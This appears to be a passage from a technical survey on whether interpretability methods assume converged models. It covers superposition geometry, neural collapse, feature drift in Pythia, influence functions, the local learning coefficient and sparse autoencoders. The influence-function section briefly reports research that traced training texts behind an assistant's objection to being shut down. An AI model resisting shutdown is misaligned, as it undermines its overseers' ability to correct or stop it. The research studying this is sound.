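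$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the result depends on the sparsity.

- **Features usually on.** The two most important features get directions at right angles, and the network ignores the other three.
- **80% sparsity.** The four most important features form two antipodal pairs, in which one direction is the exact opposite of the other. The network ignores the fifth.
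- **90% sparsity.** All five features share the plane as a pentagon.

Suppose that only one feature is on, at strength 1, that all directions have length 1, and that the biases are zero. The output for every other feature is then the cosine of the angle between its direction and the active feature's, except that ReLU turns negative values into zero. Antipodal pairs cause no error in this case, because the cosine between opposite directions is −1. In a pentagon, the active feature's two neighbours are each 72 degrees away, so their outputs are 0.31 instead of zero. The network can reduce this error by making the biases slightly negative and the directions longer.

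In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) calculated the ideal values for equally important features that occur strictly one at a time. In the best pentagon, each direction has length 1.170 and each bias is −0.282. The table uses these values to compare the pentagon with a square, which represents features 1 to 4 and ignores feature 5. The features are numbered in order around each shape.

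| Features on, at strength 1 | Outputs of the square | Outputs of the pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.09, 0.14, 0, 0, 0.14 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.14, 0, 0, 0.14, 1.09 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.51, 1.51, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.56, 0, 0, 0 |

If features only ever occur alone, the pentagon is better. Its total squared error averages 0.016, against 0.067 for the square, which misses feature 5 completely. But when features 1 and 3 occur together, the pentagon outputs neither of them and instead outputs feature 2, which is absent. The square also fails on that pair, although it reconstructs features 1 and 2 exactly when they occur together. As features occur together more often, such errors add more to the average error, and eventually the network does better by representing fewer features.

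Elhage and colleagues measured how much room each feature gets with a quantity they call its dimensionality:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, a member of an antipodal pair scores 1/2 and a corner of a pentagon scores 2/5. In networks with 400 equally important, equally sparse features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at a few such fractions. Others included 2/3, for triangles, and 3/4, for tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues thought that some of this structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly peculiar to the toy model.

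The shapes distort when some features are rarer than others. When Elhage and colleagues made one of five features rarer, the pentagon at first only stretched. Once the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution switched to two antipodal pairs and no longer represented the rarer feature. The properties that a language model represents probably differ in frequency by factors of thousands or more, so we shouldn't expect a language model to contain regular pentagons, however long it trains.

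### Networks that settle in the wrong shape

The published shapes are the arrangements with the lowest loss, and training doesn't always reach them. Elhage and colleagues found that gradient descent had trouble moving from one shape to another, especially with only two dimensions, so they trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. For some small networks in a related experiment, they trained 1,000 copies and showed the best.

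Chen and colleagues studied what happens before a network reaches the minimum, using six features in two dimensions. They proved that several regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero. Training slows near such a point even if a better arrangement exists elsewhere. The table gives the loss for three of these polygons.

| Arrangement | Loss |
|---|---|
| Pentagon, with the sixth feature ignored | 0.0687 |
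| Pentagon, with a constant guess for the sixth feature | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 |

In one set of runs, networks started with their features arranged close to a square and trained for 4,500 epochs on 1,000 examples. Another 400 networks started from more varied arrangements. The loss typically stayed flat for a long time, dropped suddenly, and went flat again. The flat stretches matched the critical points, and some networks moved from a square to a pentagon.

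None of the networks moved from a pentagon to a hexagon, although the hexagon's loss is 22% lower than the better pentagon's. Chen and colleagues say the move may be possible but very unlikely at any given step. A network at the pentagon would therefore look converged by any practical test. Someone who took its arrangement as the best one for the task would be wrong, and would miss a feature the network had room for.

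The amount of data can affect which arrangement is favoured, separately from the number of training steps. Chen and colleagues calculated which arrangement is most probable after $n$ examples, which is a question about ideal statistical inference and not about gradient descent. The favoured arrangement is the one with the smallest value of

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n + c.$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\lambda$ measures complexity, roughly how many weights the arrangement constrains. $\lambda$ is 7 for the first pentagon in the table and 8.5 for the hexagon. The constant $c$ also differs between arrangements. With few examples, the simpler pentagon is favored. As the number of examples $n$ grows, $nL$ grows faster than $\log n$, so the hexagon is favored because its loss is lower. In the simulations, this change happened between 600 and 700 examples.

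Sudden changes also occur in larger toy networks. When Elhage and colleagues tracked each feature's dimensionality during training, some features jumped from one value to another or swapped values, and the loss dropped at the same time. They suspect that many small jumps like these also add up to the smooth loss curves of large models, much as jumps in ability do in the quantisation model of neural scaling.

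In one respect, this toy model is closer to pretraining than the addition network is. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) describes the original superposition experiments as limited to the "infinite-data, underfitting regime", where memorising examples doesn't improve a network's performance. So superposition doesn't depend on the many repetitions that produced grokking.

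### Neural collapse and why language models stop short of it

Classifiers that continue training after they have fitted their data develop a different regular arrangement, called neural collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) describes four properties of the last layer.

1. All examples of a class end up with almost the same activations.
2. The average activations for the classes, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths and are separated by equal angles. Three classes form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron.
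3. The output weights for each class point in the same direction as its average.
4. The classifier effectively picks the class whose average is nearest.

In an image classifier, the second property means that the features for cars end up as far from those for trucks as from those for dogs. The arrangement depends only on the labels and retains no information about which classes resemble each other.

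We can treat a language model as a classifier whose classes are the possible next tokens. Wu and Papyan list four conditions under which researchers normally expect neural collapse, and language models meet none of them. Wu and Papyan take their examples from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that OpenAI's models wrote using a small child's vocabulary.

| Usual condition | In Wu and Papyan's models | Could longer training meet it? |
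|---|---|---|
| At most one more class than there are dimensions | 29,233 tokens, at most 1,024 dimensions | No |
| Equally many examples of each class | 16,000 examples per token on average, with a standard deviation above 32,000 | No |
| The same input always has the same label | A comma follows "Once upon a time" only about three-quarters of the time | No |
| Training continues past zero error | One to ten epochs | No, because some contexts are ambiguous |

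The third condition alone rules out a loss of zero. If a comma follows a phrase 75% of the time, even an ideal model has an average loss of at least 0.56 nats on the next token.

The first condition rules out equal angles. For 29,233 classes, perfect neural collapse would require the cosine between any two class averages to be about −0.00003. But the Welch bound, a standard result in geometry, puts the typical (root-mean-square) cosine at 0.031 or more in 1,024 dimensions, and at 0.125 or more in 64 dimensions, the width of Wu and Papyan's narrowest models. The models must therefore represent their output tokens in superposition. This limit depends on vocabulary size and model width, so it applies to both untrained and converged models.

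Wu and Papyan trained 230 models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters. With more parameters and more training, the activations that preceded a given token clustered more tightly, and the average activations for different tokens overlapped less and spread out more evenly. The models' predictions also more often matched the token whose average was nearest. The output weights did not become better aligned with the averages. The clustering levelled off earlier in training than the other measures.

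These results suggest that more training moves a language model towards a looser version of the arrangement, in which the token directions spread out as evenly as the space allows. But the overall trend reflects differences in width, depth and number of epochs, so it doesn't show how much training length contributes. Some of the fall in overlap would occur in wider models anyway, because their minimum possible overlap is lower. Better-collapsed models also predicted held-out text more accurately, even among models that differed only in their random seed.

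This is superposition among output tokens, which researchers can count. Superposition among other features is much harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of what a language model represents.

### Similarities that fade with long training

If neural collapse removes all trace of which classes are alike, the geometry of a model that stops training earlier might be more informative. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) found this in small transformers trained on artificial languages.

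In the simplest language, each input consists of an arbitrary number, a shade of red or blue, and a variety of one of four shapes. The model must predict a label that combines the colour and shape. For example, "768, dark red, small circle" has the label "red circle". There are 800 inputs and eight labels. Nothing in the labels indicates that red circles have more in common with red squares than with blue squares.

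Zhao and colleagues measured how similar the model's last-layer activations were for different inputs, and compared the results with two ideal patterns. In the first, the similarity between two inputs depends on how many attributes they share, and in the second, it depends only on whether they have the same label.

| Pair of inputs | Similarity by shared attributes | Similarity by label |
|---|---|---|
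| Two red circles | 2 | 1 |
| A red circle and a red square | 1 | 0 |
| A red circle and a blue square | 0 | 0 |

After 30 epochs, the activations of the largest model followed the first pattern. By epoch 10,000, that pattern had weakened and the activations had moved towards the second. This shift was greater in larger models. The early pattern remained when Zhao and colleagues left out all pairs with the same label, so it wasn't just a side effect of inputs with the same label clustering together. Traces of the attributes could also remain in earlier layers after fading from the last layer.

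A researcher who examined only the converged model's last layer would have missed structure that was clear earlier in training. In-context learning similarly faded during training in Singh and colleagues' transformers.

It is unclear whether the same collapse would happen in a large language model. Zhao and colleagues point out that long passages of text are almost always unique, so the model usually sees only one continuation for each, which makes pretraining resemble their artificial languages. However, the collapse in the toy languages came late in training, in models with enough capacity to fit every example, while a large language model is very far from zero loss on its training text. Shorter contexts also recur with different continuations. For example, "San Francisco is famous for its" could be followed by "skyscrapers" or "beaches". Earlier theoretical work that Zhao and colleagues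 cite suggests that shared continuations keep related contexts close together even at the end of training.

Ordinary pretraining therefore probably stops well before the model's geometry of meaning would fade, if it would fade at all. The risk seems greater when developers fine-tune a model for many epochs on a small dataset with few distinct labels. For instance, a model trained to sort messages into "safe" and "unsafe" could meet all four conditions for neural collapse.

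### An early change in overall shape

In real language models, the simplest thing to follow is the overall spread of the activations. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, measured two properties of the activations for each document at each layer. The first, document distinguishability, compares the distance between a document's average activation and that of other documents with the spread inside the document. The second, document dimension, is the effective number of directions in which the document's tokens vary:

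$$d_C = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$th of a set of perpendicular directions. If the variance is equal in ten directions and zero in all others, $d_C$ is 10. If three directions have variances of 8, 1 and 1, it is only about 1.5.

Eight trained models from five families had similar values in their deeper layers, where distinguishability was about 1.1 and dimension was about 117. The models came from four institutions and had between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions available, yet their positions typically differed from the group's average by a factor of only 1.2. Groups of untrained networks varied by factors of 2 to 25.

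Song and colleagues then followed Pythia-1.4B through 19 checkpoints. At step 256, almost no documents had deeper-layer activations in the region typical of trained models, but by step 512 a large majority did. The model had by then trained on about 1.1 billion tokens, which is less than one token per parameter and under 0.4% of its eventual total. This change came before induction heads, which form in Pythia models at around step 1,000.

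The starting weights also happened to put the activations in that region, before early training moved them out. Song and colleagues therefore used a second test, of how the activations move from one layer to the next, and found a sudden change over the same interval. Both results come from one training run, and neither test measures superposition.

Distinguishability and dimension also can't show whether individual features have reached their final directions. Rotating all the activations together would give every feature a new direction but leave both measures exactly the same. A model can therefore acquire the overall geometry of a trained model very early, while its features are still far from their final directions.

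### What features respond to, and where they point

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) followed individual features in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They trained a separate SAE on each of four layers at seven checkpoints, from the random starting weights to the end of training. They treated features from neighbouring checkpoints as the same if their activations had a correlation of at least 0.5 across 20,000 token positions. This lets them compare which tokens a feature responds to, and which direction represents it, at different points in training.

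They concentrated on carriers, their term for features that they could match in at least four of the six checkpoints after the start of training. By step 1,000, about 0.7% of the way through training, 37 of the 51 carriers in the smaller model and 29 of the 49 in the larger one were already present. The smaller model was still very poor at that point, with a loss above 5 nats compared with about 2.9 at the end.

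At step 1,000, the carriers' responses already correlated strongly with their final responses, but their directions were nearly unrelated to their final directions. The directions moved closer to the final ones over the rest of training.

To test whether this movement mattered, Stecher and colleagues changed the carriers in the finished models' SAEs, fed the altered reconstructions back into the models, and measured how much the loss increased.

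| Change to the carriers | Extra loss, Pythia-160M | Extra loss, Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Remove their contribution | 0.90 nats | 0.52 nats |
| Put back their directions from step 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Put back the weights that detect them from step 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

Restoring the old directions was at least as harmful as removing the features. The last row also matters because a detector built for an earlier checkpoint can stop working even if the feature still responds to the same tokens. The weights that detect the feature have to change as the activations around it change.

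The finding that features settle in the first 1% of training supports only limited conclusions. The carriers are a small minority, 51 of the 2,408 features active at the end in Pythia-160M, and Stecher and colleagues selected them because they lasted, which partly explains their early stability. A simple predictor given each feature's activity at step 1,000 ranked a future carrier above another feature about 80% of the time, but only 4 of the 37 features it ranked highest were carriers.

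The carriers that affect the loss most are also hard to interpret. In Pythia-160M, removing the 19 least interpretable carriers, many of which respond to fragments of characters and encoding errors, raised the loss by 0.91 nats, while removing the other 32, which respond to features such as word endings and "however", had no measurable effect. The large increase in loss from restoring old directions may therefore come mostly from a few features that handle unusual text.

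Some of the apparent movement could come from the SAEs. Stecher and colleagues trained each one on a few hundred thousand tokens at most, and SAEs trained separately can find different directions even in the same model. Comparing two SAEs trained separately on the same checkpoint would show how much of the difference between checkpoints is noise. According to Stecher and colleagues, other groups link the checkpoints. Ge and colleagues use a single encoder for several checkpoints, and another team starts each new SAE from the weights of the previous one.

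The experiment also can't distinguish a real rearrangement of features from a rotation of the whole residual stream. Elhage and colleagues explain that a transformer's residual stream has no preferred axes, so training could gradually rotate it. Every feature's direction would then change, and directions found at an earlier checkpoint would stop working, even though the angles between features stayed the same. Researchers could tell the two cases apart by measuring the angles between all pairs of features at each checkpoint.

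One late change in Pythia-160M was more than a rotation. In the deepest layer that Stecher and colleagues examined, the number of active SAE features fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000. The effective number of directions in which the activations varied fell from 84 to 28, then to 13 by the end. A rotation would have left the second number unchanged. The change was not visible in the model's loss, which fell steadily throughout. A poorly trained SAE is unlikely to explain the drop in features, because an SAE trained on ten times as much data found almost the same number.

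By step 80,000, this model had seen about 168 billion tokens, or more than 1,000 per parameter. It was heavily overtrained by the compute-optimal standard, yet one of its layers was still about to change drastically. The deepest layer examined in Pythia-410M did not collapse in the same way, so this may be peculiar to the smaller model. But two of the larger model's middle layers also became much more compressed after step 40,000. At least by this measure, the early jump that Song and colleagues reported was clearly not the last large change in the shape of a model's activations.

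### Which geometric claims need a converged model

The claim that a language model gives its features overlapping directions doesn't depend on training to convergence. Language models typically have more output tokens than dimensions, so the tokens' directions cannot all be orthogonal. For other features, overlap is still a hypothesis, but the reasons for believing it, that there are many useful features and most are rare, apply from early in training. The toy model also predicts that overlap raises the loss less when features seldom occur together. This should hold approximately in an undertrained model, because interference raises the loss throughout training. Nobody has tested this by tracking the overlap between known features as a large model trains.

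Claims about the exact shapes that features form require more than convergence. A pentagon or hexagon is informative only if the network has found the best arrangement, and Chen and colleagues' networks could apparently stay at a worse one indefinitely. The features also have to be about equally common and important. Claims that all classes are equally far apart require training almost to zero loss, with few classes and unambiguous labels, which rules out ordinary pretraining.

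Convergence may even be a disadvantage when testing whether related inputs have similar activations, because experiments with the artificial languages show that these similarities can be strongest partway through training. A converged toy model may therefore lack similarities that it had earlier. If a language model has them, its geometry could still change with more training.

A claim about a particular direction, such as "this direction represents French", can hold in a model that hasn't converged, as long as it refers to the right checkpoint. A direction that researchers identify and test in a released model stays valid however undertrained the model is, because the released weights are fixed. But if they found the direction in an earlier checkpoint, or if developers train the model further, the direction may no longer match the feature, even if the feature still responds to French text.

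## Which interpretability methods assume a converged model?

Two methods for studying trained networks are derived by assuming that the model is at a minimum of the loss. Classical influence functions estimate how one training example affected a model, and the local learning coefficient measures how complex a solution is. Researchers have adapted influence functions to unconverged models by redefining what they estimate, and they use the local learning coefficient on these models as an approximation. Sparse autoencoders and circuit-finding methods don't require a minimum. They can still give misleading results, but most of their known failures also occur in converged toy models, so longer training probably wouldn't remove them.

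### Why influence functions need a zero gradient

An influence function uses only the trained model to estimate how its answers would change if it were retrained without a given text. For example, if a chatbot objects to being shut down, its developers can use influence functions to estimate which training texts made that answer more likely. Retraining the model without each text in turn would take far too much compute.

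Let $J(\theta)$ be the average loss over $N$ training examples, and $L_z(\theta)$ the loss on one example $z$. Reducing the weight of $z$ by $\epsilon$ means minimising $J - \epsilon L_z$ instead of $J$. Setting $\epsilon = 1/N$ removes $z$ completely. The formula then follows in three steps.

1. At the new minimum $\theta(\epsilon)$, the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) - \epsilon\,\nabla L_z(\theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

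2. This holds for every small $\epsilon$, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $\epsilon$ is also zero. At $\epsilon = 0$, where the weights are $\theta^*$, this gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} - \nabla L_z(\theta^*) = 0.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which describes how the loss curves in each direction.

3. Solving for the derivative and setting $\epsilon = 1/N$ gives the change in the weights from removing $z$:

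$$\theta_{-z} - \theta^* \approx \frac{1}{N} H^{-1} \nabla L_z(\theta^*).$$

If training stops early, the gradient at the final weights isn't zero, so the first step fails. The third step can also fail. If the loss is flat in some direction, $H$ has no inverse, and if the loss curves downwards, the formula gives a step towards a maximum instead of a minimum. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore calls the classical formula undefined for modern networks.

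A model with one weight, $\theta$, illustrates the effect of early stopping. It estimates the mean of ten numbers, which is 5, and one of the numbers is 14. The loss on a number $x$ is $(\theta - x)^2/2$, so a converged model has $\theta = 5$. Removing the 14 moves the minimum to 4, and the formula predicts 4.1.

Now suppose training starts at 0, uses very small steps and stops at $\theta = 3$. The effect of the 14 then depends on which question we ask.

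| Question | New weight | Change from 3 |
|---|---|---|
| What if training continues to convergence without the 14? | 4 | +1 |
| What if the original run had left out the 14 and stopped at the same time? | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| What does the classical formula give at $\theta = 3$? | 1.9 | −1.1 |

Continuing the training raises the weight, even though removing a large number should lower it. The weight rises mostly because the model had not finished learning from the other nine numbers.

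### Five sources of disagreement

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae et al., 2022) divides the difference between influence estimates and the results of actual retraining into five parts.

- **Warm-start gap.** Retraining from the original starting weights can lead to a different solution from retraining that starts at the trained weights.
- **Proximity gap.** To make $H$ invertible, researchers add a constant to the curvature in every direction. This "damping" also keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
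- **Non-convergence gap.** Further training without $z$ includes learning that the original run left unfinished, as in the example above.
- **Linearisation error.** The formula treats the effect as proportional to $\epsilon$, which is only approximately true.
- **Solver error.** $H$ is too large to invert exactly, so researchers approximate the calculation.

Bae and colleagues measured each part by deleting random training examples one at a time. In most of the neural networks, the three gaps were much larger than the two errors. The non-convergence gap was the largest in a two-layer transformer trained on text for ten epochs. In a small image classifier, this gap shrank with more training.

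Some researchers argue that the non-convergence gap makes influence functions more useful than retraining, because the effect of extra training is a nuisance to someone who wants to know what one example did. This seems right for questions about a particular released model, but less convincing for questions about what would have happened in a different training run.

Long training doesn't make influence functions match retraining. Bae and colleagues trained several image classifiers for at least 200 epochs on a tenth of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They compared the changes in test loss predicted by influence functions with the actual changes after retraining. The table gives the correlations for three networks.

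| Network | Retrained from the original start | Retrained from the trained weights | Modified objective (below) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With so few deletions, the correlations in the first two columns are noisy, but none indicates that the method is reliable. The classical derivation requires both a zero gradient and a single minimum, and convergence provides only the zero gradient. Large networks have many equally good solutions, and a small change can lead a new training run to a different one.

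### A repair that works on language models

The last column of the table uses what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. It replaces the training objective with one that the trained weights $\theta^s$ already minimise, whether or not they have converged:

$$\theta_{-z} = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i D_i(\theta, \theta^s) \;-\; \frac{1}{N} L_z(\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

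The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data. $D_i$, a Bregman divergence, is the change in loss on example $i$ minus the linear part of that change, so both $D_i$ and its gradient are zero at $\theta^s$. The second term pushes the model to do worse on $z$, and the third keeps the weights near their old values.

In the one-weight model, $D_i$ is $(\theta - 3)^2/2$ for every number. With no damping, the new minimum is at 1.78, close to the 1.9 from the classical formula. So at unconverged weights, the formula gives a reasonable estimate of a different quantity, the effect of making the existing model "forget" an example while keeping its other predictions as they are.

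For large networks, researchers also replace $H$ with the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$, which leaves out the part of the curvature that can be negative. They then add damping, and the resulting matrix $G + \lambda I$ always has an inverse.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied this version to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, they looked for the training texts that most influenced an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 texts shared short strings of words with the answer but were mostly unrelated to its meaning. For the largest model, the top text was a scene in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and another influential text described a man struggling to survive in a desert.

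These results cover only the MLP weights of pretrained models. Grosse and colleagues checked their approximations against the modified objective, but did not test how well that objective describes training. They expect it to miss large rearrangements of a model's representations and the formation of complex circuits.

Influence functions based on small changes around the finished weights have a serious limitation for studying how a model acquired a mechanism. In one of Power and colleagues' grokking experiments, removing 1% of the training data delayed generalisation by 40–50%. In a run of fixed length, those few examples could determine whether the model ended with a general circuit, and these influence functions could not detect that effect.

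### Methods that follow the whole run

An alternative, called unrolling, is to differentiate through the training run itself. Each gradient step turns one set of weights into the next, so a researcher can calculate how a small change in the weight given to training example $z$ would propagate through every later step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) describes an approximate version. Unrolling doesn't assume convergence or a unique minimum, and it can account for the learning rate schedule and for when the model saw $z$.

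In the one-weight model, unrolling predicts that leaving out the 14 would give a weight of 2.28. The true value, from a run without the 14 that stopped at the same time, is 2.25. If the run continues to convergence, unrolling and the classical formula both predict 4.1. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) proves more generally that the unrolled estimate approaches the influence function as training continues, under conditions that include a smooth loss and bounded weights.

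For an undertrained model, unrolling therefore comes closer to answering the original question of what would have happened without the example. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that it can also capture randomness from the order of the batches. But the effect of one example on a single run can be noisy, and the method needs information from the whole run, which outside researchers don't have for closed models. Unrolling also still computes a derivative, so it could miss a change large enough to send training down a different path.

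### The local learning coefficient on a slope

The local learning coefficient is the quantity $\lambda$ that Chen and colleagues used to measure the complexity of polygons in the toy model of superposition. (It is unrelated to the damping constant above.) To define it, start at a minimum and consider the volume $V(e)$ of nearby weights whose loss is at most $e$ higher. As $e$ shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

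$$V(e) \propto e^{\lambda},$$

apart from a possible logarithmic factor.

With two weights and the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the region is a circle of area $\pi e$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is just $w_1^2$, the second weight doesn't affect it, and the region is a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{e}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. A lower coefficient means the solution constrains the weights less.

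This definition fails away from a minimum. On a slope, the region includes all nearby downhill points, so its volume doesn't shrink to zero as $e$ does.

Researchers can still compute the usual estimate at any checkpoint. They take noisy gradient steps around the current weights $w_0$, with a penalty that acts as a tether, and calculate

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\overline{L(w)} - L(w_0)\big).$$

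Here $\overline{L(w)}$ is the average loss over the sampled weights, $n$ is the number of training examples and $\beta$ is usually $1/\log n$. If $w_0$ is at a minimum, the samples have a higher loss than $w_0$. If $w_0$ is on a slope, some samples move downhill, which lowers the estimate and can make it negative.

The size of this error is easy to work out for a bowl-shaped loss with a weak tether. The estimate is then approximately

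$$\hat\lambda \approx \lambda - n\beta\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the loss that further training could remove by reaching the bottom of the bowl. With a million examples, $n\beta$ is about 72,000, so a remaining gap of only 0.0001 nats lowers the estimate by about 7. A tighter tether reduces the error, but the samples then explore less of the surroundings. On an unfinished model, the estimate therefore mixes complexity, slope and the sampler's settings.

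Researchers who use the coefficient during training reply that they mainly compare checkpoints and don't need its exact value. The evidence for this defence is mixed. In a network that grokked, the estimate closely followed the test loss even though it used only training data. But the weight norm did much the same, so the result doesn't show that the coefficient adds anything in that setting. In a transformer trained on linear regression problems, though, the estimated coefficient fell during some later stages while the weight norm rose.

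The theory behind the coefficient doesn't describe gradient descent, so a sudden change in the estimate is best treated as a reason to look for a change in the model's mechanism. Repeating the estimate with several tether strengths would show whether the change depends on the sampler.

### What sparse autoencoders find without training

An SAE can be trained on any set of activations, including those of an untrained model, and its mathematics doesn't involve the model's loss. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights produced features that an automated test rated about as interpretable as those from trained transformers.

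This is probably because text has a lot of structure of its own, and a random network preserves some of it. A feature that responds to one word can exist because the word is common, even if the model has learned nothing about it. Researchers therefore need to show that a feature is absent from a randomised copy of the model, or that changing it affects the trained model's behaviour.

### The same features after a rotation

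A separate problem is that an SAE trained on one model may not work on a slightly different one. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested this on nine Pythia-70M models trained from different random seeds. It measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. An SAE trained on one seed scored below 0 on the others at every site from the third layer onwards.

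McCann then used a single batch of text to fit a rotation between the two models' activations, and applied the same SAE again. The table includes the same test on a 104,000-parameter transformer that tracks nested brackets, which McCann kept training for up to 10,000 steps after its held-out accuracy passed 99.99%.

| Networks compared | Explained variance without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
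| Bracket model, different seeds | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Pythia-70M, different seeds | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Bracket model, steps 30,000 and 58,000 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.98 to 0.999 |
| Pythia-70M, steps 3,000 and 143,000 | −0.86 | 0.73 |

The bracket model fails in the same way as Pythia when the seed changes, so undertraining can't be the main cause. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so training doesn't favor any one orientation.

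Stecher and colleagues' work on feature drift left open whether features rearrange during training or the whole space rotates. The last row shows that rotation accounted for much of the change in the one layer McCann tested. But an SAE trained on the right checkpoint scored 0.907, so 0.73 leaves a sizeable part of the change unexplained. The earlier checkpoint had already seen about 90 tokens per parameter, more than four times the compute-optimal ratio. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post about the study, McCann calls the rotation test the most dubious part of the experiment because it used one layer, one seed and one pair of checkpoints.

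Two results also cast doubt on whether the features are the same after rotation. In the bracket model, random activations with the right averages and correlations scored 0.94 to 0.98, so a high score doesn't require the right features. A stricter test is whether a feature responds to the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's responses in two seeds rose from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation. Depending on the layer, only 15–51% of features reached a correlation of 0.5.

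When McCann trained a separate SAE on each seed, almost all of the dictionary directions from intermediate layers had a close match in the other seed's SAE, with an average cosine above 0.9. This result is particularly hard to explain because the fitted rotations looked completely random, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions should leave a direction nearly perpendicular to where it started, with a typical cosine of about 0.04. The SAEs may have started from the same random directions, many of which hardly moved. Comparing SAEs with different starting weights would test this.

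### Do reconstructions work less well on later checkpoints?

In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) studied seven language models at eight checkpoints each. They split the activations at six layers into components using four standard mathematical methods, none of them an SAE. They then replaced the activations with a reconstruction from only some of the components and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

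In five of the seven models, the disturbance tended to be larger at later checkpoints. The rank correlation between checkpoint and disturbance was 0.83 to 1.00 for the three Pythia models and 0.75 to 0.85 for OLMo-1B. EuroBERT-210M showed the opposite trend (−0.79 to −0.62), and results for EuroBERT-610M were mixed. The disturbance was generally small. When Bernas and colleagues chose the components that best preserved the predictions, they kept about 6.6% of the available total and lost 0.8 percentage points of accuracy.

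Sharper predictions could explain the rise. An early checkpoint gives similar predictions whatever the context, so damage to its activations has little to disturb. Bernas and colleagues' mathematics makes this more precise. For small errors, the disturbance is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar\lambda\,R,$$

where $R$ is the average squared reconstruction error and $\bar\lambda$ measures how sensitive the predictions are to errors in those directions. The disturbance can therefore grow even if the reconstruction is just as accurate.

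But sharper predictions don't always increase sensitivity. Suppose a model chooses between two words, and the reconstruction changes the difference between their logits by 10%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions is about 0.0003 nats if the model gives its preferred word a probability of 62%. It rises to 0.002 at 88%, then falls to 0.0001 at 99.97%, because the same relative change in logits barely alters a very confident prediction.

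The comparison between models also counts against a simple version of this explanation, in which sharper predictions produce a larger disturbance. Pythia-410M predicts text better than Pythia-70M, so its predictions should generally be sharper, but the disturbance was smaller in Pythia-410M in 93% of matched comparisons. However, Pythia-410M is also wider, which could be hiding an effect of sharpness.

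Another possible cause is the selection of components. Bernas and colleagues used the same penalty on the number of components at every checkpoint, so the balance between size and accuracy could shift during training. To separate these explanations, they could report $R$ and $\bar\lambda$ at each checkpoint. They could also compare the disturbance with the effect of replacing the layer's activations by their average, which shows how much the predictions depend on that layer.

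The study clearly shows that reconstruction error is a poor substitute for testing the model's behaviour. The components that best preserved the predictions had a median reconstruction error of 0.96, where 1 is the error from using the average activation. Components chosen to minimise reconstruction error had a median of 0.22. Only a small fraction of the activations' variation seems to matter for the next prediction, so a reconstruction with high error can still preserve that prediction.

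### A shortcut that can fail at convergence

Circuit searches like Tigges and colleagues' save time by using gradients to estimate the effect of replacing part of a model. In the simplest version, attribution patching, the estimated change in the loss from replacing a component's activation $a$ with $a'$ is

$$\nabla_a L \cdot (a' - a).$$

McCann compared these estimates with measured effects in five converged bracket models. The correlations were −0.63, −0.22, −0.19, 0.11 and 0.59. In the final checkpoint of one Pythia-70M model, the correlation was 0.05.

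Gradient estimates of the effect of removing a component can fail when the loss is very low. Suppose the correct answer's logit is 10 higher than the only alternative's, and one component contributes 12 to that difference. Removing the component would raise the loss from almost zero to 2.1, but the gradient estimate of this rise is only 0.0005 because the loss is nearly flat at the starting point. Gradient estimates can therefore be worse in a toy model trained to near-zero loss than in a language model that is still uncertain about most tokens.

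Near-zero loss probably doesn't explain the Pythia result, because the average loss of a 70-million-parameter language model is well above zero. McCann replaced the output of whole layers, which may be too large a change for any linear estimate. McCann tested only six layers and eight short passages and didn't compare the results with an earlier checkpoint, so the test doesn't show that the method gets worse with training.

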